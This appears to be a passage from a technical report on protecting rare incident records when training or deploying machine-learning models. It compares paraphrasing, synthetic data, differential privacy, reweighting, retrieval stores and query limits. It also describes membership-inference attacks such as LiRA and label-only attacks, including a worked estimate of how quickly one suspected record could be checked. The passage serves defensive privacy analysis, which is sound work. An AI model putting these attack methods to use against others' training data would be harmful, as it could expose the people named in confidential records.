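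Recognizing an edited account is also getting easier. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note that language models can now link free-text records to other information on a large scale. They discuss draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. A dataset would fail that test if colleagues could recognize one technician from an unusual account, however well the editing hid everyone else. The rules protect people rather than companies, so they wouldn't necessarily cover an operator that only wants to hide a failure.

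The managers could also have a language model rewrite each account in new words. This should stop the final model from reciting the original sentences, though it doesn't hide the events they describe. It may also make the original text harder to detect. In the main test by Liu and colleagues, training on paraphrases rarely made the absent originals look like training data, but with heavier fine-tuning, the originals did look more like training data.

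Rewriting is riskier for singletons because no other record in the pool can correct an error it introduces. If the rewritten account of a blocked intake says that staff closed a valve when they opened it, that error will stand, whereas thousands of other records would outweigh the same error in a routine case.

Replacing the accounts with *synthetic ones* goes further, but a generator has to learn about blocked intakes from the same single record. It may leave them out, so that a model trained on the synthetic accounts learns nothing about them, or it may produce accounts that reveal the original. In data-free distillation, the final model was trained only on synthetic images, none of which directly carried the planted images' wrong labels. The attack still identified 72.2% of the planted images, presumably because the final model learned from the predictions of a teacher model trained on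 the real data. Some earlier work had argued that this method was private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals. The managers could make the same mistake if they found no familiar sentences in the synthetic accounts and concluded that the originals were protected.

### Stronger protection for some records

Feldman suggests giving different groups different levels of privacy. Rare records are often more exposed, which is a reason to give them the stronger protection. However, a model can learn from routine records even under strict privacy, so giving those the stronger protection would better preserve accuracy.

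Suppose the managers give singletons an epsilon of 0.5 and leave the other records unprotected. By the earlier calculation for ten equally common responses, the model's error on new incidents rises by at least 6.7 percentage points, the same minimum as if every record had an epsilon of 0.5. Giving singletons the weaker protection instead avoids this loss, but they are the records that most need protection.

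Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, tried the privacy-first approach on CIFAR-10. They calculated how exposed each image was from the gap between LiRA's two curves and gave exposed images less weight in training:

t = (average with − average without) / √(variance with + variance without)

weight = exp(−max(0, αt − β))

They set both α and β to 2 in the main comparison and added random noise to the gradients. The attack's AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.671, compared with 0.756 when they used noise alone. Based on their figures, the share of training images identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from about 18% to 0.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 70%.

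*Example: in the earlier LiRA example, the outlier's averages differ by 5 and the routine pump failure's by 0.5, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. The pump failure keeps a weight of 1. The outlier's weight is 0.006, so it counts about 1/160 as much.*

Oversampling does the reverse by giving rare records more weight. The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that rare images were unaffected, because an average can hide a loss on them and the researchers didn't report their accuracy separately. An accuracy of 70% is also low for this dataset, so the networks may not have learned much from rare images in the first place. The method has no formal guarantee, and calculating the weights requires training many reference models.

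To protect rare values in logs of how people use a language model, *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes completely hiding any value whose share is below a threshold. The system randomly changes common values before releasing them, so that only their overall frequencies can be recovered. In a small simulation with 1,000 users, 20 categories and a threshold of 1%, the four rarest categories stayed hidden and the recovered frequencies of the others were roughly right.

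The proof behind the shielding is weak at these settings. It limits an attacker's chance of telling one rare event from another to

exp(−2n × (threshold − frequency)²)

With 1,000 users and a frequency of 0.25%, this limit is 89%, which rules out very little. The rare categories stayed hidden because the simulation did not release them individually.

The system is designed to stop outsiders from training on the logs, and Gaikwad states that fine-tuning would get "no signal for rare" events. That would be a failure for the pool, where a 1% threshold would leave only kinds of incident with at least 500 records visible. Under the Zipf pattern, these are the eight most common kinds, which account for about 24% of incidents.

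Gaikwad acknowledges that such a system would have to distinguish sensitive rarity from statistical rarity. This distinction suggests that sensitivity is a better basis for unequal protection than rarity. A blocked intake that newspapers have already covered is rare but no longer secret. A technician's medical emergency during a routine leak is sensitive even though the leak is common. Operators could mark sensitive details when they file a report. Setting the protection by counting similar records would complicate the guarantee, just as calculating training weights from those counts would.

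### Keeping the records out of the model

The managers could also leave the rare accounts out of training and put them in a searchable store. When an engineer describes a new incident, the system finds the most similar accounts and gives them to a language model, which uses them to suggest a response. One record can be enough, since the model doesn't have to learn from it in advance. Deletion is also much simpler. Brännvall and colleagues point out that records in storage attached to a model can be erased in the ordinary way, whereas a trained model may retain what it learned from a deleted record.

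Keeping a rare record in a searchable store doesn't resolve the conflict between learning from the record and hiding it, because a distinctive answer about blocked intakes still reveals that the record exists. The language model might also repeat the record in its answer. And if an engineer searches for "no flow at the inlet" and the search fails to match a record that says "a plastic sheet blocked the intake", the engineer gets no benefit from the record.

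A store lets its managers limit access to engineers from the twenty operators, record each search, and show only the response and the reason for it instead of the full account. They could restrict an especially sensitive account to the operator that filed it, but then the other nineteen couldn't learn from it. They would also have to keep the system's answers out of later training data, or the accounts could end up in a model after all.

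Limiting access to a trained model also helps protect the records it was trained on. Brännvall and colleagues compare releasing a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, with letting people send it questions. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, attack them without limit and keep them forever. The provider of a query service can restrict who uses it, how many questions they ask and what the answers contain, and can shut it down if a better attack appears. However, users keep the answers they have already received, and a future attack could exploit those.

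Returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, removes the information that most strong attacks use, but labels can still reveal which examples were in the training data. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences, including HAMP, which disguises the model's confidence. Against HAMP, the LiRA attack identified only 2.1% of ordinary training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An attack that ignored confidence and checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 slightly altered versions of each image identified almost three times as many.

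*Example: the service allows each user 100 questions a day, and an attack needs 18 questions per record. Checking all 50,000 records would take one user about 25 years. Checking whether the plastic-sheet account was in the training data would take less than a day.*

Limiting the number of questions protects the pool as a whole much better than it protects one rare incident that someone already suspects. Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts. Checking users' identities makes that harder, but an attacker may be a legitimate user, such as an engineer at a rival operator.

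If the managers want to release a model, they could train it in a *secure processing environment*. As Brännvall and colleagues describe it, the operator controls access and nothing leaves without review. The review is the best time to test the model by attacking it, because the original records are still available and the reviewers know which ones it was trained on.

An attack may fail only because the test was too weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, reviewers should expect one flag among 1,000 training records even when nothing leaks, and two or three real leaks would hardly stand out. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want reviewers to check each test on cases with known leakage and to report results for the most exposed records separately. For the pool, reviewers would plant invented rare incidents before training and then try to detect them.
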